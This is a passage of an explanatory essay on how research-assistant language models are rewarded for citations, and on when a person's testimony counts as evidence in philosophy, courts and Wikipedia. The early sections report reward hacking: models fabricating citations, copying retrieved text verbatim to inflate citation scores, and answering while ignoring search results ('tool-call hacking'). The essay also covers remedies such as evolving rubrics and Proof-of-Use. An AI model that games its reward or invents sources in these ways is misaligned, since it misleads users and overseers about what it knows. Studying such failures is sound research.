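Citation quality improved during training. According to *DEEPRUBRIC*, DR Tulu's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 65.3% before reinforcement learning to 88.6% after 1,900 steps, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 73.7%. DeepRubric's own model improved from 83.9% to 91.5% in precision and from 61.4% to 72.2% in recall.

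It is less clear how much of this the citation reward caused. Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because its score had stopped improving and the extra calls to the judge were slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, which suggests that the improvement fades without the reward. But when they split one training run into two, with and without the citation reward, both versions performed about equally well overall. They conclude that the rubric produced most of the general improvement.

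### Did training teach models to invent citations?

DR Tulu's reward at least checks that a cited passage exists. Many training methods don't, so a model trained with them might learn that any reference is enough. Naboulsi tested this idea in a pre-registered study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. For a third of them, the right answer was a well-known source. For another third, the source was real but obscure, so a model was unlikely to remember it. The rest had no correct source, so any citation given as an answer had to be false.

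Twelve models answered the questions without a search tool. They were four successive versions of each of three open models: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The first version, the base model, was trained only to predict text. The second was also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the third was further trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, and the fourth was the finished model. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. The study then used databases and an LLM judge with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

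On the questions about obscure sources, an estimated 4.8% of the base models' answers contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with 56.7% of the finished models' answers. Part of this increase is because the finished models cited sources more often. Between 76 and 84% of their answers contained a citation, compared with 5 to 21% of the base models' answers.

The timing of the rise also fits poorly with reward hacking in the narrow sense. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times after the next stage, with no further increase at the end. Most of the change therefore came while the models were imitating examples, before they had received any score to exploit. (The examples could still reflect somebody's preference for answers with citations.)

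Changing the prompt gave clearer evidence. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the share of the post-trained models' answers that contained a fabrication rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Among base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because they stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points.

Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also used a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Fabrication in the post-trained models was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for length. Asking for sources therefore increased fabrication, though partly because it produced more citations, and a single invented reference counted against an answer.

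When the study later added three models, the difference shrank from 47.8 points to 41.5. The increase among post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall among base models almost disappeared, because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models do. The paper does not explain why.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi reasoned that if models learn to fabricate because it earns reward, training should increase fabrication most on questions about real but obscure sources, which a model cannot recall but might appear to know. This preregistered prediction failed. Each further stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor only 1.09 times as large on obscure questions as on well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21, which includes no difference. With fifteen models the ratio was 0.93, so fabrication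 rose slightly more slowly on obscure questions, if anything.

The first of these results is weak evidence against the prediction, because a study with twelve models had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, which is less than ideal under the study's strictest threshold but high enough to make a large concentrated effect unlikely. Training seems to have raised fabrication broadly instead.

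In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a careless grader would reward the behaviour. He built a simple preference model that used only the number of citations in an answer, whether their format was correct, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. The preference model was built from Tülu 3 answers and tested on 3,600 pairs from OLMo 2, where it preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time.

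When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, close to chance, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations. Convincing author names and journal titles added almost nothing. This shows that a plausible reward could favour the models that fabricate more, but nobody trained Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 with this preference model. Real graders may also behave differently, since neither the people nor the AI judges in Hou and colleagues' experiments clearly preferred more citations.

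Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is instruction-following. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a model asked for two citations, with no way to look any up, may produce two that look right because it is complying, without having learned to exploit a reward. The control for length does not separate these explanations, since a request for citations is also an instruction. Researchers would have to change the reward itself to separate them, for instance by training two copies of one model, one with a reward that counts citations and one with a reward that checks them.

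The differences between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. In a sample of 150 citations, all labelled by hand by one person, the checking system caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated. The models are open, have at most 72 billion parameters and had no search, so the figures are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

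Both explanations suggest that developers should check that cited works exist before rewarding them. DR Tulu's V term does this with almost no computation, because the program only has to compare each identifier with a list of retrieved passages. When a model cites from memory, the check requires searching outside databases, which are incomplete.

### Repairs

Checking that a source exists prevents only one way of gaming the reward. Shao and colleagues mention a model copying retrieved text word for word to maximise its citation precision. A copied sentence passes every citation test but may contribute nothing to the answer. The instructions for the support judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* may encourage this copying, because they describe a fully supported statement as one that is "almost identical" to parts of the source.

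DR Tulu's remedy is to keep rewriting the rubric during training. Another model compares the eight answers to a question and proposes new criteria, including negative ones that penalise bad habits such as copying. In a small demonstration, a model training on a single request for a survey paper began to answer in Python code. The evolving rubrics began to penalise this, and the code became less common.

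This works only while the answers differ. The program discards any added criterion on which all eight answers score the same, because it cannot help rank them. If all eight pad their citations, or all eight leave out the resident's claim, a criterion against doing so has no effect. GRPO has the same limitation because it learns only from differences within a group. A fault is therefore easiest to correct early, before every answer has it.

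A second approach is to reward the content more accurately, so that less depends on citations. In a test reported in *DEEPRUBRIC*, researchers replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Rubrics built from a structured collection of evidence scored the original above the corrupted version in 93.9% of the pairs, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question and a single search. Such rubrics help prevent false claims from being accepted, but they don't help with true statements that the collected evidence doesn't cover.

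Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, address a different problem, which they call tool-call hacking. A research model may learn to run searches and produce correct answers without relying on what the searches return, so its citations don't reflect how it reached those answers. In an extreme test, the researchers replaced the search results with the single word "content". A model trained in the usual way, with rewards for format and correct answers, carried on as though it had found the information.

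Their method requires the model to state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, which ones it is using. It earns +1 if this statement is in the right form and cites real identifiers, and −1 otherwise. The training program then alters the evidence and measures how the statement changes. Let q be the model's probability of answering "helpful" with the real results and q′ its probability with the altered ones:

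- If the model said "helpful", the program replaces the cited passages with text on unrelated subjects, and the reward is q − q′.
- If the model said "not helpful", the program replaces one result with an invented passage that seems relevant to the question, and the reward is q′ − q.

A model earns a reward of 0.7 if its probability of answering "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when its evidence is removed, and nothing if it would have answered "helpful" anyway. Another reward measures whether the cited evidence supports the final answer, but training gradually replaces it with a reward for a correct answer.

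Ma and colleagues used an LLM to mark the answers. Their model got 67.2% right on HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, compared with 61.7% for a model with the same tools and ordinary rewards. On a similar set, 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. Testing two altered steps per answer instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. Without the reward for support, training became unstable and often collapsed.

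The method tests whether the model responds to evidence, not whether it judges evidence well. The invented passage in the second test need not be true, and the model earns more reward the more readily it calls that passage helpful. Rewarding relevance is reasonable at that step, but the test doesn't teach the model to doubt a relevant source that is false, such as the bixonimania preprints. The test also measures only the "helpful" statement, so a model could in principle learn to make that statement sensitive to the evidence while ignoring the evidence in its later reasoning.

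An answer based on the user's testimony scores no better here than in DR Tulu. The total reward is the average of three parts: the citation statements, the response to altered evidence, and the final answer. A model that answers from the resident's account without searching has no citation statements or evidence to alter, so it gets 0 for the first two parts. Early in training, the third part mostly measures support from cited passages, so the model gets almost nothing for that either. Even at the end, when the third part measures only correctness, a correct answer based on her account earns at most a third of a point, while one that cites a search result can earn more than twice as much.

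## When a person's word is good evidence

DR Tulu and Proof-of-Use both give a model little reward for relying on a resident's account of a flood. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good her account is as evidence. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and courts decide it case by case. Both give a person's word some weight, but they disagree about how much a hearer must know about a speaker before believing her.

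### Reasons to trust the speaker

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what witnesses report. He argued that we have reason to trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts and that people tend to have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught lying.

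On this view, trust should rise and fall with experience. Hume thought a hearer should become suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak either hesitantly or too forcefully. He did not list the lack of a written record as a reason for suspicion.

Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the case for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, says that Hume is usually read as a reductionist. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* argues instead that Hume had no theory of testimony and thought people naturally accept what they are told.

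The philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised the main difficulty for reductionism. Hume appeals to "our" experience, but most of that experience reached us through other people's reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example in which I may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's, so I either reason in a circle or never finish. Nobody has personally checked enough claims in history, medicine and geography to know that testimony in general is reliable.

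In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker, who appears below) accepts this point but denies that it matters. She argues that a hearer has to establish only that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, not that people in general tell the truth. The speaker must be sincere, and she must be competent, meaning that if she sincerely asserted the claim on this occasion, it would be true. Someone who is wrong about many things can still meet both conditions when she describes her breakfast, and a generally reliable person may not be competent when she is emotionally involved.

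According to Fricker, a hearer may assume by default that a speaker is sincere, as long as the hearer stays alert for signs of deceit. The hearer may also assume by default that the speaker is competent on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, familiar objects in front of them and very recent events in their lives. On other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

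The resident's report has parts on both sides of this line. Water in a school is hard to mistake for anything else, but after four decades she could easily have the year wrong. On Fricker's account, a hearer should therefore ask how she knows it was 1987. An answer such as "my daughter started there that September" would make the date much more credible.

The weakest part of Fricker's account is her psychological claim that few people are expert liars and that a speaker's manner very often betrays insincerity. Michaelian (*In defence of gullibility*, 2010) argues from research on lie detection that monitoring speakers works no better than trusting them blindly. The best-known summary of that research, by Bond and DePaulo in 2006, found that people correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. They therefore accepted 53% of the lies, so a hearer's impression that a speaker is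 honest has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15 (0.61 / 0.53).

This is a serious objection to judging witnesses by their faces, but it does not apply to asking a witness where she stood or how she remembers the date. Those questions test her competence, and Fricker herself thinks that a speaker's manner reveals little about honest mistakes. A verifier that reads only text therefore loses less than one might expect by not seeing the speaker.

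### Trust unless there is reason for doubt

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, thought people are born with a "principle of credulity", a disposition to believe what others tell them. *T. Reid's argument* quotes his case against Hume from the *Inquiry into the Human Mind* of 1764. Reid pointed out that small children believe almost everything and learn caution later, whereas if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they do.

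This explains where trust comes from, but doesn't show that it is justified. To argue that it is, Reid compared testimony with the senses. Nobody can prove that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses at some point, yet we are entitled to believe what we see until we have reason to doubt it. Reid thought the same applies to what other people tell us. On this view, called non-reductionism, a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker unless the hearer has evidence that the statement is false or probably false.

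Coady also imagined a community of Martians whose reports never match the facts, and argued that a visitor could never work out what their words meant. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, which favours Hume's view, summarises the principle behind this argument as the idea that many beliefs must be true for communication to be possible. If so, we do not discover that testimony is generally reliable by checking reports one by one.

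In reply, Fricker agrees that words would lose their meaning if nobody ever told the truth, but she thinks a language can survive a great deal of falsehood. The minimum amount of truth it needs also applies to the community as a whole, so it doesn't limit how often one speaker may lie or how often people are wrong about one subject. Coady's argument rules out a world in which testimony is nearly all false, but it gives no specific reason to believe a particular report about 1987.

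Critics also accuse non-reductionists of permitting gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you see aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and it seems to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that the notebook is wrong, but believing it seems irrational because you have no idea whether aliens keep honest diaries or use these words as we do.

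Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson, respond that the hearer must also watch for reasons to doubt. This requirement handles many cases of gullibility, but it brings their view close to that of Fricker, who argues that a duty to watch constantly for warning signs is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker. The two sides still disagree about why trust is justified. In practice, both would let a hearer believe a stranger's directions to a hotel unless she learned that a different hotel was paying the stranger.

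### The reliability of what is said

Lackey shifts the emphasis from what speakers believe to what they state. In her best-known example, described in Zimmerman's (2008) review of her book *Learning from Words*, a teacher believes the biblical account of creation on religious grounds but keeps her faith out of the classroom and teaches evolution accurately. Her pupils learn the true origin of the species from her, although she does not believe it herself. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable, even if her beliefs are not.

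Lackey also requires the hearer to have at least some positive reason to accept the statement. Her view therefore takes a condition from each of the older positions, and a belief can be unjustified because of either the speaker or the hearer. In another of her examples, Fred's reliable friend Helen sincerely but wrongly tells him that Lucy is an expert on birds. Lucy then tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. Lackey holds that Fred isn't justified in believing this, because Lucy's statements about birds are unreliable.

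Zimmerman objects that Fred has done nothing wrong, since anyone with Helen's recommendation would have trusted Lucy. Lackey answers that she uses "justified" for beliefs formed in a way that is likely to lead to the truth, so the word describes Fred's belief, not his conduct. Zimmerman finds this use unhelpful, but the distinction is useful for verifiers. A fact-checker that accepted in 1950 that humans have 48 chromosomes would have been in Fred's position, with good reasons for trusting sources that were wrong.

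Zimmerman's other objection is that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people who conscientiously teach what they don't believe, so a listener is usually right to care what a speaker really thinks. This is a fair point about conversation, but many written records resemble the teacher's lessons. A flood register can be reliable even if the clerk who copies the entries into it has no opinion about any of the floods.

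### Published sources are testimony too

The register also shows why testimony and documents are not really rival kinds of evidence. Somebody saw the water, or heard about it from a householder, and told the clerk. A newspaper report of the flood would probably rest on interviews with people like the resident. Chimurenga Chronicle's *Where People are Knowledge* presents the same argument from Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, that books are themselves based on interviews. Even with a scientific paper, readers mostly take the researchers' word that they ran the experiment and recorded the results correctly.

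Publication can add checks. An editor may have questioned the story, the author may have a reputation to lose, and other witnesses can contradict a fixed, dated text. These checks raise a report's likelihood ratio when they are present. An anonymous web page may have had none of them, and then it is testimony from a speaker nobody can question.

Hume discusses a miracle report that had almost every advantage, including publication in a respected book. The Roman historian Tacitus, who had a reputation for candour, wrote that the emperor Vespasian had cured a blind man with his spittle. The eyewitnesses stood by their story even after Vespasian's family had lost power and could no longer reward them for lying. Hume still rejected the report because he thought false testimony was far more common than miracles.

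### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put numbers on the resident's word. Suppose that she would report the flood with a probability of 0.8 if the water had reached the school, and 0.1 if it had not. The 0.1 covers lying, confusion with another year, and stories that she has heard so often that she now thinks she saw the events herself. Her report has a likelihood ratio of

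P(report | flood) / P(report | no flood) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

If the odds were 1 to 1 beforehand, they are now 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If a second, equally reliable resident independently remembers the flood, the odds are multiplied by 8 again to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985.

The second report adds nothing if the second resident merely repeats the first. He would then say the same thing whether or not the flood had happened, so his report has a ratio of 1. Real witnesses are often somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that the second resident is repeating what the first one told him, and suppose that otherwise he relies on his own memory. Once the first report is in, the second has a ratio of

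[c + (1 − c) × 0.8] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.1]

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Ratio of the second report | Probability of the flood after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0.985 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 |

Even a 20% chance of copying cuts the value of the second report from 8 to 3, so it is worth checking whether the two have discussed the flood and whether their accounts share an odd mistake, such as the wrong name for the head teacher. The same arithmetic applies to web pages copied from one article.

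Hume describes an extreme case of dependence. In his example, 120 witnesses, many of them respectable Parisians, swore to one of the miraculous cures reported at the tomb of the Abbé Paris. If their reports had been independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, they would have overcome almost any doubt. Hume answered that religious zeal can produce any amount of testimony for an absurdity. On that account, the reports were dependent because the witnesses shared a motive that would have led them to testify whether or not the miracle had happened.

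The number of people asked also matters. Suppose a journalist questions 50 residents and publishes only the accounts of two who remember the flood. If there was no flood and each resident independently has a 0.1 chance of reporting one, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.97. For a reader who knows only that at least two of the 50 remember the flood, the probability that it happened rises from 0.50 to about 0.51. A verifier should therefore also want to hear from people who do not remember the flood.

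Those people's answers are evidence too. If the first resident reports the flood and an equally reliable neighbour, asked separately, says it never happened, the neighbour's answer has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. This treats every answer other than a report of the flood as a denial. The combined odds are 8 × 0.22, or about 1.8 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.89 to 0.64.

Testimony can also be weighed against a lack of records. The empty web search described earlier had a ratio of about 0.91, so one resident's report still leaves the probability at 0.88. A missing entry in the district's flood register would be stronger evidence against the flood, with a ratio of about 0.15. In that case, one report brings the probability back only to about 0.54, and two independent reports bring it to 0.90.

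An unusual claim needs more witnesses. Suppose the resident says the water reached a church on a hill, and the probability of this was 1 in 1,000 before she spoke. Her report raises it to only about 0.8%. Two independent witnesses raise it to 6%, three to 34% and four to 80%. This is the sensible part of Hume's rule that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. He allowed that if authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days in 1600, philosophers ought to accept that it happened and look for the cause.

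The calculation also supports Fricker's advice not to treat a claim's unlikelihood as evidence that the speaker is untrustworthy. The low starting probability already accounts for how surprising the church story is. A verifier that also lowered the resident's ratio from 8 to 2 because the story sounded strange would count the same doubt twice.

### Unfair discounts

The numbers 0.8 and 0.1 are assumptions about a particular speaker, and a hearer's assumptions may be prejudiced. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her central example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

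Believing someone less than she deserves is not always an injustice. Hume tells of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports were true, but the prince had never seen anything like ice, and Hume thought he had "reasoned justly" in requiring very strong testimony. The prince made an honest error, because his doubt came from his experience of water and he would have doubted any speaker. Miranda Fricker likewise does not count innocent mistakes as injustices. In her account, a prejudice resists contrary evidence because its holder has some emotional or other stake in keeping it.

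This suggests two tests for whether a discount is justified. It should rest on something that affects whether the report is true, such as poor eyesight, a financial interest or the passage of 40 years, and it should shrink when the speaker provides evidence against it, such as a diary entry from the day. If someone lowers the resident's ratio from 8 to 2 only because of her accent, the probability of the flood falls from 0.89 to 0.67, and no diary would fully correct the error.

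The first test is harder to apply when membership of a group does bear on reliability. People who lived far from the river probably know less about the flood, and a hearer may reasonably use this before she knows anything else about a speaker. She goes wrong if she keeps using it after she gets better information, such as the fact that this speaker was a pupil at the school. Hume does not always observe this difference. He gives good reasons for doubting the first five books of the Bible when he argues that they were probably written long after the events and that no other testimony confirms them. But he also calls the people who produced them "barbarous and ignorant", which judges a whole people.

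The residents of Flint easily pass the tests. Many of them reported the colour and smell of the water in their own homes, which is clearly the kind of thing Elizabeth Fricker thinks people get right. In 2017 the Michigan Civil Rights Commission concluded that systemic racism had contributed to the crisis. Language models discount some speakers too, and experiments have begun to measure by how much.

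### How courts admit testimony

Courts can't believe every witness, and they have to reach decisions even though philosophers disagree about when to trust testimony, so US federal courts set conditions on it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify only about matters she has personal knowledge of, and her own testimony can be enough to show that she has it. The resident could tell a court that she saw water in the school. The other side could then cross-examine her about where she was standing, how she remembers the year, and whether she stands to gain from the answer.

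The rules are stricter about hearsay, a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. By this definition, the Parish Chronicle of 1988 is hearsay and the resident's testimony in court is not, but an automated fact-checker ranks the Chronicle above the testimony.

In practice, courts admit much hearsay under a long list of exceptions. Many of these cover statements that people have good reason to get right, such as routine business records, public records, and what patients tell their doctors to get treatment. Two exceptions would help with evidence about the flood. One covers documents from before 1998, if a party can show that they are authentic. The other covers reputation in a community concerning events important to its general history. A residual exception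 covers other hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness.

A real case closely resembles the flood example. In 1957 the courthouse clock tower in Selma, Alabama, collapsed. The county blamed lightning, which its insurance covered, and pointed to charred timber in the debris. To explain the charring, the insurers produced an unsigned local newspaper article from 1901 about a fire in the courthouse during its construction. In *Dallas County v. Commercial Union Assurance* (1961), a federal appeals court allowed the article as evidence. The judges reasoned that a small-town newspaper was unlikely to have invented a fire in the courthouse, and that after more than half a century an eyewitness would probably be less reliable than a report from the time.

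The resident's memory of 1987 is open to the same doubt, so a newspaper from that week would probably be better evidence. But the court reached its conclusion by comparing the two sources of error in that case, not by assuming that print is always better.

Canadian courts also look at the circumstances of each hearsay statement. *R. v. Khelawon* (2006) concerned residents of a retirement home who had told the police about assaults and had died before they could testify. The trial judge admitted their statements, but the Supreme Court held that the central one, a videotaped statement by a badly injured man, should have been excluded. He might have fallen, the cook who found him might have influenced his account, and nobody could question him about either possibility. The statement may well have been true, so excluding statements that cannot be tested risks rejecting true ones.

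### Oral history in court

That risk is greatest for societies that kept their histories by word of mouth. Nobody alive has personal knowledge of events two centuries ago, and the people who did can't be cross-examined. If a court admits only documents, it will hear mostly from the people who wrote them, who may be the other side in a land claim.

In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1997, hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed title to a large area of the province. As part of the evidence, the Gitksan offered the *adaawk*, a collection of sacred oral tradition about the ancestors, histories and territories of their houses. The Wet'suwet'en offered the *kungax*, a spiritual song, dance or performance that ties them to their land. The trial judge admitted this evidence but gave it no independent weight as proof of the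 detailed history of the land.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly for this reason. It held that judges must adapt the laws of evidence so that oral histories stand "on an equal footing" with the documents courts are used to, as quoted in EBSCO's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*. The Court noticed that the trial judge's objections applied to oral histories in general. If they were enough to dismiss an oral history, none could ever count for anything, however carefully a community had preserved it. The judge had in effect given a whole class of evidence a likelihood ratio of 1 without examining the particular reports. According to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, the new trial never took place, so no court ever decided how much weight this evidence deserved.

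The Supreme Court of Canada added limits in *Mitchell v. Minister of National Revenue* (2001). Grand Chief Michael Mitchell claimed that the Mohawks of Akwesasne had a right to bring goods from the United States into Canada duty-free for trade with other First Nations. The Court repeated that the rules of evidence are not "cast in stone", but required evidence to be useful and reasonably reliable. Alexi's *Oral History and the Court of Appeal in Mitchell v. M.N.R* explains that oral history can be useful by describing ancestral practices for which there is no other evidence and by giving the Aboriginal perspective on the right. A court should not reject oral history merely because it contains elements of mythology or lacks precise detail.

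The Court admitted the evidence but still ruled against Mitchell, because it found too little to show that trade across the St Lawrence River had been an important part of Mohawk life before Europeans arrived. It also warned judges not to give evidence more weight than it can reasonably support. Equal footing therefore gives oral history the same chance to persuade as other evidence, but how much weight it receives still depends on the case.

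Critics doubt that judges provide even that chance. Napoleon (2014), in *Delgamuukw*, calls the courts' continuing treatment of oral histories as cultural artefacts "appallingly ethnocentric". She describes how the trial judge responded when a Gitksan witness, Gwaans, presented her *adaawk* as evidence of land ownership. If a judge treats such an account as a sample of culture rather than a claim about who owned the land, admitting it makes little difference.

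### Wikipedia and the oral citations project

Wikipedia's rule is much simpler than a court's. Under its verifiability policy, an editor who adds material must be able to cite a reliable published source that directly supports it. Other editors may remove anything that needs a citation and lacks one. The policy used to describe its threshold as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, explains that editors may not add a statement simply because they believe it is correct, and that a published source is not enough if the statement is false.

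In 2011 Prabhala tested an alternative in India and South Africa with a grant from the Wikimedia Foundation. The Oral Citations Project recorded interviews with people about what they knew, so that Wikipedia articles could cite the recordings. *People are Knowledge* (Krishna, 2011) introduces a documentary about the project. The Centre for Internet and Society's *When Knowledge Isn't Written, Does It Still Count?* reports that Prabhala presented the work in Haifa that year and that some critics wanted Wikipedia to rethink the whole Western tradition of footnotes.

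One of the project's examples was brewing beer from the marula fruit, in which women in Limpopo, a province of South Africa, are experts. Another was Dabba Kali, a game children play in the north of Kerala, in India. The Centre for Internet and Society found that neither subject had citations in official sources, in print or online. Under the policy, a visiting journalist could establish how to make the beer by interviewing a woman who had brewed it all her life, although the woman's own account would not be enough.

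The project's own description, reproduced in No Tech Magazine's *People Are Knowledge* (2012), concedes that printed works take time and care to produce and that restricting the sources "makes the enterprise workable". But it objects that books come mostly from rich economies. CUNY Academic Commons' *Oral Citations on Hindi Wikipedia* quotes a related criticism: the assumption that anything noteworthy will have a written source may hold for Western countries, but people in India and South Africa rarely write down local information.

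Wikipedia's editors have good reasons for caution. Most of them are strangers, often anonymous, and they cannot question a witness. If a recording were enough, an editor could interview a friend and cite the result. Choosing whom to interview, and whom to believe when two people disagree, is also a form of original research, which another core policy forbids. Prabhala is right that authors rely on interviews too, but a good publisher checks an author's work before printing it, while anyone can upload a recording without a check.

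These objections are weaker for some claims than for others. A marula brewer is describing her own work, has little reason to lie about it, and has neighbours who could correct her. A recording would let readers hear exactly what she said, which a journalist's summary would not. Oral citations are much riskier for disputed claims, such as which family owned a field, because the speakers have an interest in the answer and an editor could choose the ones who agree with him. A rule could admit the first kind of claim and exclude the second, but applying it would take more judgement than the present rule, which requires only a link. Wikispore's *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge*, a later proposal for oral citations, still lists its stage as "Brainstorming / Exploring".

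Wikipedia's rule governs what volunteers may put in an encyclopaedia, and leaving out a true statement about marula beer does not imply that it is false. A verifier that uses Wikipedia as its only evidence uses that editorial rule as a test of truth. FActScore would give the brewer's correct account of her own recipe no credit because no book records it, even though someone could have written one by asking her.

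## Which sources models believe, and which true claims lose

Language models favour some kinds of source over others, but nobody wrote their ranking down, so researchers have to infer it from the models' answers. Wikipedia's preference for published sources, by contrast, is a written rule that editors can argue about.

### A ranking learned in training

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) inferred which sources models believe, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They invented 373 people, places, organisations and other subjects so that no model could have learned the facts in training. They paired a table of facts about a subject with a copy that differed in one value, such as a date of birth, making 7,440 pairs in all. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals, and asked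 the model which value was right.

Let C be a prompt with two unattributed tables, A and B. Let C′ be the same prompt with A attributed to source x and B to source y. The model's preference for x over y is

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the value in table A. The researchers averaged SP over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because an option's position also affects the answer. If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.70 with them, SP is 0.20, or 20 percentage points. In that case the source labels have affected the model as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3.

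All 13 models favoured a value with a source of any type over one marked as having no source. Eleven favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

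Nothing in the tables showed which value was right. Yet when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% on average, even with the sources shown. Asking a model how it ranks sources is not a reliable way to learn its ranking either. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one source more credible but had favoured the other when choosing between tables.

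### Repetition outweighs the ranking

The ranking broke down when the social media user's table appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against extra support for the conflicting value, in three different arrangements:

| Support for the social media value | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
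| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

The models still favoured the government's value when one table gave the social media value, but all of them switched when two tables did, even when both copies came from the same user.

Corroboration should work in nearly the opposite way, because a claim gains support from independent witnesses, not from copies. The models may be right to give little weight to a second user, since one user could have copied the other, but they are wrong to give so much weight to a duplicate. Doing so also puts unrecorded claims at a disadvantage, because the resident in the flood example describes the water once, while a search may return the same mistaken article from six websites.

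Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore fine-tuned one of the smaller models, Gemma-3-4B. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answered a prompt U in which each table appeared once. The copy in training, the student, answered both U and a prompt R in which one table appeared twice. Training minimised

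L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term keeps the student close to the original ranking, and the second trains it to give the same answer whether or not a table is repeated.

The student's training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but the effect of training carried over to other sources. In tests of a government source against an unattributed one, training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

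This makes the ranking more stable, not more accurate. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's preferences, so any mistake in them survives.

### Labels on the author

Models choosing between the fictional tables had only source labels to go on. A grader usually has a whole answer to read, so a label ought to matter less. Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), using six judges, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each text with a line about its author, asked for a verdict, then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the judges chose a factual answer when it had the favoured label.

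| Judge | Human over AI | Older over younger | Educated over uneducated | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 12 | 14 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 9 | 14 | 3.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 21 | 32 | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 | 7 | 36 | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 13 | 36 | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 17 | 51 | 76.0% |

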